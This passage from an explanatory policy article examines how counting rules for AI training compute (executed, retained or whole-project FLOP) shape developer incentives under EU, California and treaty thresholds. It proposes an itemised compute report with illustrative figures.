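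Both positions make sense because the thresholds have different purposes. A treaty against catastrophic risk has to cover any model above a certain level of danger, and developers need less compute to reach that level every year. The AI Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. A regulator that wanted to cover a fixed level of danger would have reason to lower the EU's figure instead of raising it.

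### What developers would do differently

Counting executed work puts developers with unreliable hardware at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is small, since crashes usually add only a few per cent to the count, and developers already have a strong financial reason to prevent them.

The effect on deliberate rollbacks could be worse. Suppose a company discovers halfway through a run that its data contained instructions for making a weapon. The safest response may be to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw that text and train again without it. Under a hardware count, the retraining adds to the total, so a company near the threshold might instead keep the weights and try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. A regulator could prevent this by exempting retraining that a developer documents as a safety measure, but then it would need to examine the reason for each rollback.

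If only retained work counts, developers have a reason to train many continuations from the same checkpoint and discard all but the best. A company could train a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then train ten continuations with 10^24 each. It would report 6 × 10^24 for the base and the continuation it kept, although its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The gain in capability might be modest, since choosing the best of ten adds much less than ten times the training would. But the company could also split the continuations into shorter stages and keep the best at each one, and the final chain of checkpoints would look like an ordinary run.

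A rule that counts the whole project's compute has the opposite effect, because every experiment adds to the final model's total. Small test runs help a developer avoid failures in the large run, and some test whether a method is safe. A company close to a threshold could stay under it by running fewer of these tests, or by assigning them to a later model or a separate subsidiary. Large laboratories do the most research and would be affected first, but they can also absorb the cost most easily. A growing company that has never been above a threshold has more to gain from cutting back on tests.

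The Commission's rule gives providers a reason to publish synthetic data, since the compute used to generate public data isn't counted. Publishing could benefit other researchers, but it would also give others the data used to train the model's most valuable abilities, so few companies are likely to do it only to lower their compute total. Buying data from a supplier with poor records is probably a more attractive way to lower it.

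None of these rules count compute used after a model's release. Ansari notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order attached any obligation to it. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or attempt each task many times. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more compute after release. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Developers have an incentive to shift compute from training to use whichever training count a law adopts, and a stricter count strengthens that incentive.

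### An itemised report

Much of this conflict comes from asking a single number to serve several purposes. A report with one line for each kind of work would let each regulator add up the lines that its own law counts. The following example extends the 10,000-chip run with invented figures for work that the developer did on other chips:

| Kind of work | FLOP | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Retained steps, without recomputation | 8.3 × 10^24 | ±5% |
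| Recomputation | 2.9 × 10^24 | ±10% |
| Rolled-back steps, without recomputation | 4.4 × 10^23 | ±10% |
| Generating private data and rollouts that the developer kept | 3 × 10^23 | ±10% |
| Generating private data and rollouts that the developer rejected | 9 × 10^23 | ±40% |
| Running teachers and reward models | 2 × 10^23 | ±20% |
| Training teachers and reward models | 2.0 × 10^24 | ±10% |
| Abandoned branches and failed runs | 1.0 × 10^24 | ±20% |
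| Experiments and evaluations | 1.5 × 10^24 | ±30% |

Rejected data has the widest range because the developer may have bought some of the data from a company that didn't record what it threw away. Several totals follow from the same lines:

| Purpose | Lines included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting performance from scaling laws | Retained steps | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Checking the run against hardware records | Retained steps, recomputation and rolled-back steps | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP |
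| EU threshold, without rolled-back steps | Retained steps, all generated data and running the teachers | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU threshold, with rolled-back steps | The same lines and rolled-back steps | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Upper limit for any reading of SB 53 | Every line | 1.76 × 10^25 FLOP |

California's regulator would only need the last row. The widest possible total is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide what "the original training run" includes. For the Commission, the outcome depends entirely on whether rolled-back steps count, which its guidelines leave open. It could give the provider an answer on that one point.

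Rounding 1.01 × 10^25 to two significant figures gives 1.0 × 10^25, which would not meet the threshold because only totals greater than 10^25 do. A provider should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold and round it only for the notification.

If every error in the EU total went in the same direction, the figure including rolled-back steps could be as low as 9.3 × 10^24 or as high as 1.10 × 10^25. That error of about 9% is much smaller than the 30% the Commission allows, but the range still includes the threshold. A cautious provider would notify the Commission and, if it thought the model unremarkable, contest the presumption.

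The report also has to state which utilisation measure it uses. Averaged over the full 30 days, this run's HFU is 45% and its MFU is 34%, or 32% if the developer counts only retained steps. All three figures are correct and use the same peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, so the report should name the measure, the peak, the number format and the period. It should also account for idle time by giving chip-hours, which total 720,000 for this run.

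A few notes would prevent most of the remaining misunderstandings. The developer should identify any inherited weights and say which other models share them, so that nobody counts the compute behind those weights twice. It should mark generated data that it has made public, because the EU doesn't count the compute used to generate it. It should explain any deliberate rollback that discarded more than a few per cent of the run. Regulators could let developers group minor items into one line, as long as their total is too small to move the model across a threshold.

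A company could file the full list through EU SEND, the platform providers already use for their EU notifications, and publish only the totals, stating which lines each total includes. Companies would resist publishing the full list because it reveals how much they spend on data, teacher models and failed ideas. EU SEND keeps the documents confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
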